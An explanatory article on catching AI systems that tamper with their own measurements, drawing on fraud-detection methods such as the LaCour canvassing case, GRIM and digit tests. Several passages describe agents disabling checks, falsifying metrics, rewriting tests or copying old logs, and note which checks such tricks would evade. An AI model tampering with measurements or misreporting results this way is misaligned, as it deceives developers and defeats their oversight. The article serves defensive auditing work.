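# Detecting Tampered Outcome Measurements in AI: Consistency Tests from the Study of Fabricated Data

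## Tampered measurements and fabricated data: the shared problem

People judge most AI systems by measurements. A programming model passes or fails automatic tests, users rate a chatbot's answers, and an AI agent that runs experiments reports a table of results. Developers also train systems on such scores, reinforcing behaviour that scores well. Each measurement stands in for an outcome that people care about, such as whether the program works, the answer is true, or the experiment produced the reported numbers. A system that can influence the measurement can therefore score well either by achieving the outcome or by altering the measurement.

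Measurement tampering means making measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model that forces its tests to pass instead of completing the task. Medicine and psychology have an older version of the problem. Some researchers invent patients or questionnaire answers, and the fabricated data get past editors and reviewers because they look like data from a successful study. Statisticians look for fabrication with consistency tests, which check whether records agree with arithmetic, with each other, or with the account of how they were produced. Some of these tests would probably catch an AI that tampers with measurements, but others rely on weaknesses of human fabricators that an AI may not share.

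### What counts as tampering

The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal note on "eliciting latent knowledge" from the AI alignment theory group ARC, describes several cameras pointed at the diamond and a robber who may tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. Suppose the vault also has a scale under the diamond and a thermometer on the wall, and that an AI guards it and can reach every instrument. The outcome is whether the diamond is still there, and the pictures and weight readings are measurements of that outcome. If the diamond is gone but every sensor still indicates a diamond, the case is what Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. They wrote a version of the vault in computer code to test detection methods.

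A wrong reading can come from an honest mistake or a fault rather than tampering, as when someone sets a scale to ounces instead of grams or a camera freezes on last week's picture. Trials with many hospitals often have this problem. *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* sorts odd data into data-entry errors, misunderstandings (such as a hospital recording in the wrong unit) and suspected fabrication. It defines suspected fabrication as an unexpected pattern that clinical differences, data-entry errors and misunderstandings don't explain.

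True readings can mislead an owner too. Suppose seven of the vault's ten sensors indicate an empty plinth, and the guard passes on only the other three readings, unaltered. Researchers can also report trial outcomes selectively. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a project that examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that they had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without disclosing it. A related habit in psychology is p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until something looks like a finding. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, distinguish p-hacking from fabrication, which creates new false data, and from falsification, which alters real data. In the vault example, inventing a week of scale readings and editing those from the three hours after the theft would both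 be tampering. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a researcher has p-hacked or made data up. The social psychologist Dirk Smeesters admitted to leaving out data to get a significant result. When the investigating committee wanted to check whether he had also made data up, he reported that the data had been lost with a home computer.

A measurement can also mislead because it checks too little. If the owner checks only whether the vault door is locked, an AI can lock the door of an empty vault, and the lock sensor will still be right. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits existing flaws in the scoring, from reward tampering, which alters the scoring itself. A replica diamond is hard to classify this way, because the robber touches no sensor and every reading is accurate. Roger and colleagues count such decoys as tampering, though they admit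 that the label depends on how precisely the developers wrote down the goal. They also require the measurements to be good enough that they would not all go wrong together by chance, which is a more useful condition. An empty vault can pass the lock check without anyone trying, whereas a rock that matches a diamond in weight, hardness and shine must have been picked for the purpose.

### Why forged data are a useful precedent

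Someone who fabricates trial data knows what a good result looks like, so they can produce a convincing headline figure and pass the obvious checks, such as having enough patients, plausible ages and an effect in the expected direction. It is harder to reproduce the features of real data that nobody explicitly asks for.

To fake the diamond in the vault, the AI has to show a diamond on camera and a weight near the right value. To be convincing, it also has to reproduce the small changes in the weight from hour to hour, the slight rise when the vault warms up, and the guard's shadow, which crosses both camera pictures at the same minute from different sides. A real diamond in a real room produces these details without the owner specifying them, but a tamperer has to fabricate each one. Roger and colleagues expect that AI systems that tamper will likewise have to reproduce the relationships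 between measurements that normally arise by default. Crone and Green write that human fabricators may overlook how real variables are related or find those relationships hard to imitate.

Partial tampering also leaves evidence. If the AI hacks only one of two cameras, their images contradict each other. If it fails to protect the diamond and hasn't tampered with anything, all the sensors tend to turn negative together. Disagreement between sensors is therefore better evidence of tampering than uniformly negative readings are, although tampering that succeeds completely produces no disagreement.

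Two honest counts of the same thing rarely agree, and a forger who doesn't know how much they vary by chance may invent counts that agree too closely. *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (The Longest Now, 2012) reproduces a 1941 essay in which the geneticist illustrates this with two closely matched pairs of mice, each with 25 young. One pair has 10 black and 15 white young, and the other has 15 black and 10 white. A gap that large occurs by chance in about 26% of cases, but a forger unaware of this would write 12 and 13 for one family and 13 and 12 for the other.

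Haldane then satirically described three orders of faking. First-order faking makes the totals miss the theoretical ratio by a believable amount. Second-order faking does the same for every family within the total. Third-order faking makes the misses vary as they would by chance. A Berlin biologist named Moewus, who counted types of algae, had evidently done no second-order faking. His figures fitted theory so well that if every human being had repeated the work monthly for a trillion years, they might have expected one fit as good. Haldane concluded that a person "finds it very hard to imitate the disorder of nature".

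### What a statistical test needs

Suppose the diamond weighs 100 grams and the owner reads the scale every hour. The readings differ a little because of vibration and air currents. Their *distribution* is the pattern of how often each value occurs. In this case, many readings are near 100.0 and very few are below 99.5 or above 100.5. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the readings scatter, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose it is 0.2 grams for this scale. When a distribution has the common bell shape, about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean, or between 99.8 and 100.2 grams in this example. A *correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If the scale reads slightly high on warm afternoons, weight and temperature have a positive correlation.

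Now the AI lets the diamond be taken and fabricates 20 hourly readings, all between 99.8 and 100.2. Each reading is plausible, and the mean is right. But a genuine reading has a 0.68 probability of falling in that range, so the probability that 20 in a row would do so is 0.68^20, or roughly 1 in 2,000. This is a *p-value*, the probability of a pattern at least this extreme if the records are genuine. It is not the probability that the records are genuine, which also depends on how common tampering is.

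An investigator picks a threshold, perhaps 0.01, and raises a flag when the p-value falls below it. A flag is a reason to investigate but does not establish tampering. At that threshold, about 1 honest vault in 100 is flagged by chance, which is called a *false alarm*. Someone who tests 1,000 honest vaults should therefore expect about ten false alarms. Running many tests on a single set of records also makes false alarms more likely. Haldane's example is a family of 19 black and 6 white mice where theory predicts equal numbers. A departure that large has a probability of 0.0146 in any one family, but the chance of at least one in a set of 20 families is about 25%.

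The figure of 1 in 2,000 depends entirely on assuming that an honest scale's readings follow a bell curve, have a standard deviation of 0.2 grams, and vary independently. If the scale instead drifts slowly, each reading lies close to the one before. In the extreme case, 20 readings carry little more information than one, and a single reading falls inside the band 68% of the time, so the suspicious record would be quite ordinary. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, reached the same conclusion about the baseline table, which compares a trial's randomised groups before treatment. They found that inconsistency with chance is extremely difficult to prove without information about how the variables in the table correlate.

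A test needs a model of what honest data look like. Sometimes the model comes from theory, as with Haldane's mice. Otherwise it has to come from reference data, which are comparable records that the investigator knows are real. The expectations in *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* come from earlier studies or from the trial's other hospitals. For an AI guard, Roger and colleagues assume that reference data can come from easy cases, in which people understand the AI's actions well enough to rule out tampering. But honest records from harder cases may look different for innocent reasons, and the owner has no simple way to find out how different.

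### Where the comparison may fail

People choose numbers by habit, and some tests for fabricated data exploit this. Angelike and Musch (2025) analysed sequences from 830 people who each tried to produce 200 random digits from 1 to 9, in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*. People avoid repeating a digit and favour digits they have not used for a while. A model of such habits predicted the next digit correctly 26.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

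Language models also have habits when they write numbers directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that various models give each whole number when asked for a random one. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made these probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison. The tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten or the ends of the range. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for numbers from 15 different distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each, and tested the answers against each distribution at a threshold of 0.01. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

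This is only limited reassurance, because an AI need not make the numbers up unaided. The usual practice, as Zhao and colleagues note, is to have the model write a short program that calls a numerical library. The library's output shows none of these patterns. In a comment printed after Haldane's essay in The Longest Now, the mathematician T. W. Körner concluded that the cheaters have won, because computers now do the extensive calculation that higher-order faking used to require.

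Data forged with a computer may still be detectable, because the computer draws numbers from the forger's description of honest data, and that description can leave out a correlation the forger never knew about. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* took genetic measurements from 100 tumour samples and added 50 fakes, made with random numbers, resampling of real values, or imputation (statistically filling in missing values). Machine-learning models separated real from fake with near-perfect accuracy using digit frequencies. But the models were trained on labelled fakes, and someone checking an AI's measurements for tampering may have none.

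A more serious difference is that a dishonest researcher can write false records but does not usually control the hospital's blood analyser, whereas an AI may control both the records and the instrument. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents disabled checks, leaked the answers or falsified intermediate metrics. It adds that an agent which rewrites its own supporting software can carry such changes from one version to the next. In the vault example, if an AI swaps the diamond for a perfect replica, the cameras still record real light, at true times, with natural noise, so no test of the recordings will find anything wrong. ARC proposes instead to examine the model that predicts the pictures to find out whether the diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason". ARC concedes that it does not yet have an adequate notion of the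 kind of explanation this requires, but people investigating a human forger cannot look inside the forger's mind at all.

### Four kinds of check

It helps to sort checks by what they require, since an investigator rarely gets everything at once.

Some checks need only summaries, such as averages, percentages and counts. If the guard reports a visible diamond in 93% of 20 inspections, the report is wrong, because with 20 inspections every percentage is a multiple of five. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, assembled 21 checks on clinical trials that require no patient records, and warn against treating the result as a test for fraud, since honest error generally remains possible. Users took a median of 45 minutes per trial. Summary checks take little effort and anyone can run them, but a forger who invents the individual records first, and then calculates the summaries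 from them, will pass the arithmetic checks.

Row-level data are the individual records, one for each hourly weight or each patient. An investigator can use them to examine scatter, repeated values and correlations between sensors. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* applies the IPD Integrity Tool to a group of fertility trials, and 18 of the tool's 31 items need individual participant data. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined such data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of them.

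Provenance is the recorded chain from a reported result back to the work that produced it. For the vault, this means the original camera files, their times, the door log, and a record of which device produced each number. Likewise, if an AI agent reports an experiment, its logs should contain a matching run. Simply asking for the data can be informative. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how the journal editor T. Miyakawa requested the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 at once, and he rejected all but one of the remaining 20 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results.

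A fresh measurement means going back to the outcome itself. The owner opens the vault and has a jeweller test the stone, or installs a camera that the AI cannot reach, since one it can reach adds little. This is usually the most expensive check, and some outcomes can no longer be measured. The result can also take a long time to have any effect. Nobody else ever managed to repeat Moewus's experiments, yet by Körner's account scientists went on citing him until 1953, twelve years after Haldane's essay.

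## Comparing the data with the account of how they were collected

Any set of records comes with an account of how someone collected it, and the account has implications its author may not have considered. Suppose the guard in the vault reports that the scale weighed the diamond every hour for a week. There should be 168 readings, they should drift a little as the vault warms and cools, and the scale should be a model that can store hourly readings. An investigator can write down the account and work out what the records would look like if it were true, then get the row-level data and compare them with those expectations and with reference data.

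A canvassing study from 2014 is a good case to follow, because the people who exposed it published their dates, calculations and code.

### The canvassing study

In *When contact changes minds*, published in *Science*, LaCour and Green (2014) reported that a single doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser could raise voters' support for same-sex marriage. They also reported that it made voters feel warmer towards gay people, and that this change lasted more than a year. Michael LaCour was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green was a professor at Columbia.

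The measurements came from a survey that voters supposedly believed was unrelated to the canvassing. In each round, or wave, they gave their view of same-sex marriage on a five-point scale and rated gay men and lesbians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. LaCour posted a dataset covering 11,948 voters in two studies. Each study had supposedly recruited its own voters, in a different part of Los Angeles County, partly by asking participants to refer people they knew. More than 12% of the voters invited had agreed to take part, and nearly 90% of those had answered again later.

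David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to extend the study and used LaCour's data to plan their own. Early in 2015, they were surprised that voters' answers were much steadier from wave to wave than in any other survey they had seen, and that the response rates were very high. They set these doubts aside and launched a pilot on May 6. Far fewer people responded than they expected from LaCour's figures.

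On May 15, Broockman and Kalla contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work, hoping to learn its methods. The firm didn't know the project and had never employed the staff member they asked for. It said it could not have done much of the recruitment that the article described. Broockman and Kalla went back to the data that day and, with the Yale statistician Peter Aronow, had a report ready two days later.

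Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, list eight irregularities and say that no single one is definitive. Before describing them, they checked that the file they had was not simulated data, perhaps from a course, posted by mistake. The file exactly reproduced an estimate published in LaCour (2014), an effect of 6.8 thermometer points.

### Where the first answers came from

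The thermometer answers in the first wave looked like real survey answers, with clusters at the values people tend to choose. Broockman suspected that they were real but came from another survey. The most likely source was the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, a national survey. LaCour and Green had taken their question's wording from it and had access to its data, and few other surveys asked about feelings towards gay people in this way. Kalla found a copy of the data in files another researcher had posted with an unrelated article.

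The investigators compared the two sets of answers with the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. For each value on the scale, the test compares the share of each set that lies at or below that value. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. It is 0 if the sets have identical distributions and 1 if their ranges don't overlap.

Suppose four people in one town answer 20, 45, 50 and 90, and four in another answer 55, 60, 80 and 100. Three quarters of the first town's answers are at or below 50, and none of the second town's are, so D is 0.75. If the two towns had the same distribution of opinion, samples this small would produce a D at least this large about 23% of the time. Larger samples make large values of D less likely to occur by chance. With 12,000 answers in each set, D would exceed about 0.018 by chance only 5% of the time.

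For LaCour's first wave and the national survey, D was 0.0087, with a p-value of 0.48. Nowhere on the scale did the two shares differ by as much as one percentage point. Broockman and colleagues ran the same test against several other surveys:

| Reference data | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 national survey, all respondents | 0.0087 | 0.48 |
| 2012 national survey, Californians only | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
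| Miami survey, 2015 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Philadelphia survey, 2015 | 0.28 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| American National Election Study, 2000 | 0.25 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| American National Election Study, 2002 | 0.28 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| American National Election Study, 2004 | 0.26 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

(Many people give the same thermometer answer, and the test assumes that ties are rare, so the p-values are approximate.)

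A p-value of 0.48, normally no cause for concern, was suspicious here because the account of how the data were collected implied a difference. Los Angeles County voters referred by acquaintances should not look exactly like the whole country, and certainly should not resemble it more closely than they resemble other Californians. LaCour's two studies also matched each other (D = 0.014, p = 0.85), although they had supposedly recruited in different parts of a very diverse county.

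A match with one survey is informative only if other surveys gave different distributions of answers to this question. The samples also have to be large enough, because with 20 voters the test would have failed to find a difference from almost any survey.

### How the later answers gave themselves away

In the second wave, voters answered the thermometer question again. People don't use such scales very precisely, so someone who answers 60 in March may answer 75 in April without having changed their opinion. Yet in LaCour's data, voters' answers hardly changed between the two waves.

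Broockman and colleagues predicted each Study 2 voter's second answer from the first with a straight line. The slope was 0.966, so a voter who started 10 points higher than another ended about 9.7 points higher. The first answers had a standard deviation of about 28.5 points, and the second answers scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 7.87. Squaring a standard deviation gives a *variance*, and variances from separate sources add up:

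- variance that the first answers predict: (0.966 × 28.5)² ≈ 758
- variance left over: 7.87² ≈ 62
- predicted share of the total: 758 / (758 + 62) ≈ 0.925

This last figure, *R-squared*, means that the first answers accounted for about 92.5% of the variation in the second, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.96. If the correlation had been 0.7, the scatter around the line would have been about 20 points instead of 8. Broockman and colleagues call feeling thermometers notoriously unreliable and describe these answers as steadier than nearly any survey item they knew of. But they give no figure for an ordinary thermometer, so this part of their case relies on their experience.

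In Study 1 the correlation was even higher, at 0.998, but this may have had an innocent cause. According to an early version of the article, the second survey displayed each voter's first answer as the starting position. The investigators therefore left Study 1 out of the rest of this analysis. They looked mainly at voters in the control group, whom no canvasser was meant to visit, so that any real effect of canvassing would not confuse the comparison.

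Study 2 had 1,203 such voters. In the first wave, 231 of them answered exactly 50, as one expects when people are neutral or unsure. In the next three waves, only 34, 23 and 20 did. The people who had started at 50 were now spread around it in a bell curve, with answers such as 47, 56 or 41. The number who answered exactly 0 rose from 1 in the first wave to 38, 38 and 45 in the later ones.

A simple computer program would produce both patterns. Suppose it takes each first answer, adds a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.4, and rounds the result. Only about 1 in 21 people who started at 50 would get 50 again, so the cluster there would disappear. Someone who started at 4 could get −5, which the scale doesn't allow. If the program replaces negative numbers with 0, a new cluster forms at 0. All 38 voters who answered 0 in the third wave had indeed started near the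 bottom of the scale.

The program would also produce too few unusual answers. In a large survey, a few people usually misread the scale, click carelessly or change their minds completely. None of the 3,160 later answers in this group differed markedly from what you would get by adding bell-curve noise to the first answer.

A change in the survey's format after the first wave might have removed the cluster at 50. But a new format should affect all the later waves in similar ways, so a voter whose answer rose in the second wave would tend to have a higher answer in the third as well. Instead, the investigators found that once they knew a voter's first answer, the second didn't help them predict the third.

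The correlations fit the same explanation. If every later wave is the first wave plus independent noise, the correlation between two later waves should be roughly the product of their correlations with the first. The second and third waves correlated with the first at 0.972 and 0.959, which gives a product of 0.932, and the actual correlation between them was 0.931. Real voters' first answers contain as much error as their later ones, so there is no reason for all the later answers to be scattered around the first.

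Finally, Broockman and colleagues tried the procedure themselves. They took the national survey, added noise with a standard deviation of 8.4, and cut the results off at 0 and 100. The result did not differ significantly from LaCour's third wave in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (D = 0.033, p = 0.22).

If their explanation is right, the random numbers themselves were fine, and the mistake was to treat each voter's answers as a fixed value plus a little noise. An AI that writes a short program to fabricate measurements could easily make the same mistake, since bell-curve noise is the obvious thing to add.

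Thinking about how canvassing works revealed another irregularity. Some voters are out or don't open the door, and those whom canvassers do reach usually differ from the rest. In LaCour's data, both groups started with the same attitudes. Someone inventing data could easily overlook the expected difference, because readers of a canvassing study are rarely interested in who was at home.

### The retraction and LaCour's reply

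Green read the report on May 17 and agreed to seek a retraction unless LaCour could produce evidence against it. He made the request public two days later. *Science* published an expression of concern on May 20, according to Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015), and retracted the article on May 28.

*Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) rests mainly on two misstatements that LaCour's lawyer had confirmed. Participants had never received the cash payments that the article described, and the statement about who had funded the work was false. The notice mentions the statistical irregularities only after these, and adds that LaCour had not produced the original survey data. The data analysis had prompted the concerns, but the journal relied first on claims that it could check by letter.

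LaCour did not agree to the retraction. In a reply quoted in iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study*, he apologised for misrepresenting the payments and funding but defended the study's findings. He wrote that he had destroyed the raw data because institutional rules required it. According to the UCLA student newspaper Daily Bruin (2015), he also argued that the request for raw data was itself against the university's rules.

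LaCour's main technical objection was that the critics had picked the wrong question from the national survey and then altered the answers to improve the match. Their report does describe one adjustment, counting missing answers as 50, which it calls the usual convention. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because if his data nearly duplicated the answers to some other question in an existing survey, that would need explaining too. The lost cluster at 50 and the bell-shaped changes also don't depend on the national survey.

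Green had worked only from the files that LaCour posted. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes him as calling his failure to verify the original survey data a serious mistake. Row-level data are much better than a summary, but a dishonest colleague can fabricate the rows too.

### What a genuine study looked like

Broockman and Kalla (2016) later published their own canvassing study of attitudes to transgender people in Miami. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 (2.7%) completed the first survey, compared with 12% in LaCour's account. Canvassers then spoke to 501 of these people at their doors, and about half of the conversations were about recycling, as a placebo. The four follow-up surveys reached 429, 399, 401 and 385 of the 501.

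Broockman and Kalla's result was at least as striking as the retracted one. Conversations of about ten minutes raised warmth towards transgender people by around 10 thermometer points, and the effects lasted for at least three months. Doubting the 2014 study because its effect seemed too large would have been reasonable, but would have counted against the genuine study as well. Dropout figures would not have separated the two studies well either. In LaCour's control group, between 86% and 89% of voters answered each later wave, compared with between 77% and 86% of those whom canvassers had met in Miami. The accounts differed sharply on recruitment, and Broockman and Kalla only discovered how hard it was by trying it.

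They also posted their data and code, so anyone could check their work the way they had checked LaCour's. Kalla told Retraction Watch that by 2025 they had run at least nine or ten replications in various forms.

### How much more do row-level data reveal?

The canvassing case is a single, unusually blatant example. The anaesthetist John Carlisle collected broader evidence as an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. The 44% figure mentioned earlier comes from his audit and depends a good deal on how he chose the trials.

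In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He read each paper, compared it with its protocol and the authors' other work, and tested whether the differences in its baseline table were consistent with random allocation. For 153 trials he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He counted data as false if he found, for example, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values, incorrect calculations, or figures copied from published papers.

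He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He classed 40 of the trials with spreadsheets and 3 of those without as "zombies", meaning that false data had fatally flawed them.

This comparison overstates the value of spreadsheets if he mostly requested them for trials that already looked suspicious. Until early 2019 he requested them only for such trials, and he had spreadsheets for just 16 of 314. The journal then began routinely requesting spreadsheets for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most, and he had them for 137 of the next 212 trials. Among all submitted trials, with or without a spreadsheet, the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Authors are unlikely to have suddenly become seven times less reliable, so most of the increase probably came from examining the rows of the spreadsheets.

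Suspicion was a poor guide to where the false data were. Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 spreadsheets from the earlier period, and his totals imply a rate of about 43% for the later ones. This comparison is rough because the earlier group is so small, but his baseline tests support the same conclusion. In 61 of the 73 trials with false data, the baseline table gave a p-value above 0.01, so the trial would not have been flagged at that threshold. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) later found that problematic trials at the same journal all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to tell from the rest.

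Carlisle edited one trial's paper through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. That month he requested the trial's spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. When he sorted the patients by age, height and weight, he could see that whole segments were copies of one another. He spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet.

Carlisle's figures still depend on one person's judgement. He knew who the authors were and where they worked, and he says he trusted some of them less because of their earlier submissions. He sometimes missed false data until a second or third look. False data are also not always fabricated. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 26% of the 153 trials contained fabricated data, but that is the share Carlisle classed as "zombie", a category that also covers incompetence.

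Getting row-level data may be easier than it sounds, at least before publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 trials under review and received them for 59. After the request, six groups reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had checked them, and one group withdrew its paper without sending data. After publication, researchers no longer need to share data to get their paper accepted, and most trials do not share their data, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials.

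### The same request for an AI

A developer can likewise ask for the rows before accepting an AI's result. Suppose an agent reports that it trained a small model 40 times with a standard method and 40 times with a new one, each time from a different random starting point, and that average accuracy was 71% with the standard method and 74% with the new one. There should then be 80 training runs, each with a start and end time, a plausible duration, and a record of the model's errors falling as it trained. The developer should ask for those raw logs rather than the agent's table of results.

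To get reference data, the developer could train the model 40 times with the standard method herself, on a machine the agent can't write to. Suppose her final scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and three of her runs fail completely. If the agent's 40 standard runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and no failures, she has the same reason for suspicion as Broockman and Kalla had when nobody in the canvassing data gave a wild answer. It makes sense to begin with the standard method, as they began with the control group, because a real improvement could change how the new method's scores vary.

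With 40 scores on each side, however, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a significant difference at the 5% level only when D is above about 0.3, so a forger could get the distribution quite badly wrong and still pass. The developer can get more data by comparing the logs step by step, or by looking at the model's answers to individual test questions. But neighbouring steps of one run resemble each other, so she can't treat them as independent.

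An agent that can read old logs might also copy honest runs instead of inventing new ones. Its numbers would then have the spread, failures and small irregularities of real training, just as the first wave of the canvassing data had the irregularities of a real survey. Comparing distributions alone would not expose the copying, because honest new runs of the same method should also match old ones. The developer would have to search the archive for the same scores in the same order, or check the claimed runs against records that the agent could not edit.

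## Testing single values, averages and spreads

Investigators often have only a few averages, percentages and standard deviations from a paper or an AI agent's report, and a request for the underlying data may take weeks or go unanswered. Even these figures can reveal fabrication. The simplest check uses only division, but others rely on assumptions about how genuine figures vary, and those assumptions cause most of the problems.

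### Impossible averages

Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a report gives their average as 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can average 3.47. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers called this check the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. They applied it to 71 psychology papers that used rating scales, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible mean.

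The same check works on pass rates. If an agent reports that its program passed 87.5% of 150 tasks, the figure is wrong, because 131 passes make 87.3% and 132 make 88.0%.

GRIM assumes that every answer is a whole number and that the investigator knows how many answers there were. The second assumption often fails for innocent reasons. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 do average 3.47. If the agent left out six tasks that timed out, 126 passes out of 144 is exactly 87.5%. The agent could also get 87.5% by averaging four runs of the 150 tasks, with 525 passes out of 600. An investigator who finds an impossible figure should therefore first ask which results went into it. If the explanation is that six tasks timed out, the developer can then check whether they really did, and which six they were.

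The test catches fewer invented figures as the sample grows. When averages are given to two decimals, an invented figure passes by chance about 20% of the time with 20 people, half the time with 50, and always with 100 or more. When percentages are given to one decimal, about 15% of invented figures pass with 150 tasks, and all of them pass with 1,000 or more. The test doesn't work on benchmarks that give partial credit.

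Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations in a test called GRIMMER. If 20 whole-number answers average 3.45, they add up to 69. The sum of their squares must also be a whole number, and it must be odd because a number and its square are either both odd or both even. This sum equals 19 × SD² + 69²/20. A sum of 265 gives a standard deviation of 1.19, and the next odd number, 267, gives 1.23. If the reported standard deviation is 1.20, 1.21 or 1.22, something is wrong with the report, although the error would be hard to notice by eye. A related method called SPRITE, which *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* also lists, reconstructs sets of individual answers that would produce the reported summary. An investigator can then check whether any of these sets look like answers people would really give.

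One advantage of these checks for AI results is that a program can run them on every figure an agent reports, with very little computation. They would catch an agent that makes up a plausible table without doing the work. Like other arithmetic checks, they would miss an agent that invents individual results and then calculates the table from them. They would also miss an agent that rewrites the tests so that everything passes, because 150 out of 150 is a possible score.

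### Last digits

The next check uses the final digits of the measurements. When measurements vary by much more than ten units of their final digit, that digit is practically random. A newborn might weigh 3,412 or 3,418 grams, and nothing about the baby makes the 2 more likely than the 8. All ten final digits should therefore be about equally common, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits.

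Suppose an investigator has 200 such values and expects each digit to appear 20 times. Instead, two digits appear 36 times each and the other eight appear 16 times each. The usual way to measure the discrepancy is the *chi-square* statistic. For each digit, take the difference between the actual and expected counts, square it, and divide by the expected count:

- two digits at 36: 2 × (16² / 20) = 25.6
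- eight digits at 16: 8 × (4² / 20) = 6.4
- total: 32.0

The investigator compares the total with a chi-square distribution that has 9 *degrees of freedom*, because nine of the counts determine the tenth. The probability of getting a total of 32 or more by chance is about 0.0002.

That p-value is only right if the digits should have been uniform, and in many honest datasets they shouldn't be. A nurse who reads blood pressure from a dial may round to the nearest 10. Some scales display only even numbers. Answers on a scale from 1 to 7 have little room to vary. The problem is even worse for pass rates. On a benchmark of 150 tasks, every percentage rounded to one decimal ends in 0, 3 or 7, so the digit test would flag every developer who used the benchmark, even if all their scores were honest.

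Uniform digits can be suspicious when people would normally favor round numbers. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) examines a study by Dirk Smeesters and colleagues that asked people the most they would pay for each of two T-shirts. In the similar studies that Simonsohn collected, multiples of five were much more common than the 20% that random choice would give. In Smeesters's data, they made up about 20% of the prices. Simonsohn then ran a new survey with the same two T-shirts and found the usual preference for round prices.

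A randomised trial makes the test easier, because the investigator doesn't need to know how often each final digit should appear. If the same staff weigh and measure everyone before treatment, their rounding habits should affect both groups equally. Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues (2005), in *Are these data real?*, compared the final digits between the two groups of a trial of diet and heart disease. The digits differed significantly for 14 of the 22 variables measured at baseline. The same comparison found no significant differences in a drug trial for the same condition, although that trial had only five variables to test.

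Language models have left digit patterns too. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes how the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a trial of two kinds of corneal transplant in 2023. GPT-4, which had a data analysis tool, produced 300 patients and the false conclusion the researchers had asked for. The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the data for *Nature*. They found more ages ending in 7 or 8 than the roughly 60 in 300 that would be normal, and some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex. The example is dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old and researchers were already studying improved synthetic datasets in 2025.

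In AI experiments, the digit test is best reserved for quantities that nobody rounds, such as the duration of each training run in hundredths of a second. It could expose an agent that makes up the times itself, but it is unlikely to catch one that generates them with a random-number library.

### Spreads that agree too well

Standard deviations vary from sample to sample, just as averages do, though fewer people realise it. They vary a good deal when samples are small. If measurements follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of a sample of n people varies by roughly SD/√(2(n − 1)). With 15 people and a standard deviation of 25, that is 25/√28, or about 4.7. Three groups of real measurements might therefore have standard deviations of 21, 24 and 30. A forger who thinks the standard deviation is a fixed property of the measurement may report 25 for all three.

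Unusually similar standard deviations led Simonsohn to suspect a paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, who had predicted that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed at the level in between, and then poured hot sauce for somebody else to consume. Each group had 15 people. Those on the stage poured about 40 grams on average and those in the pit about 86, yet the three groups' standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

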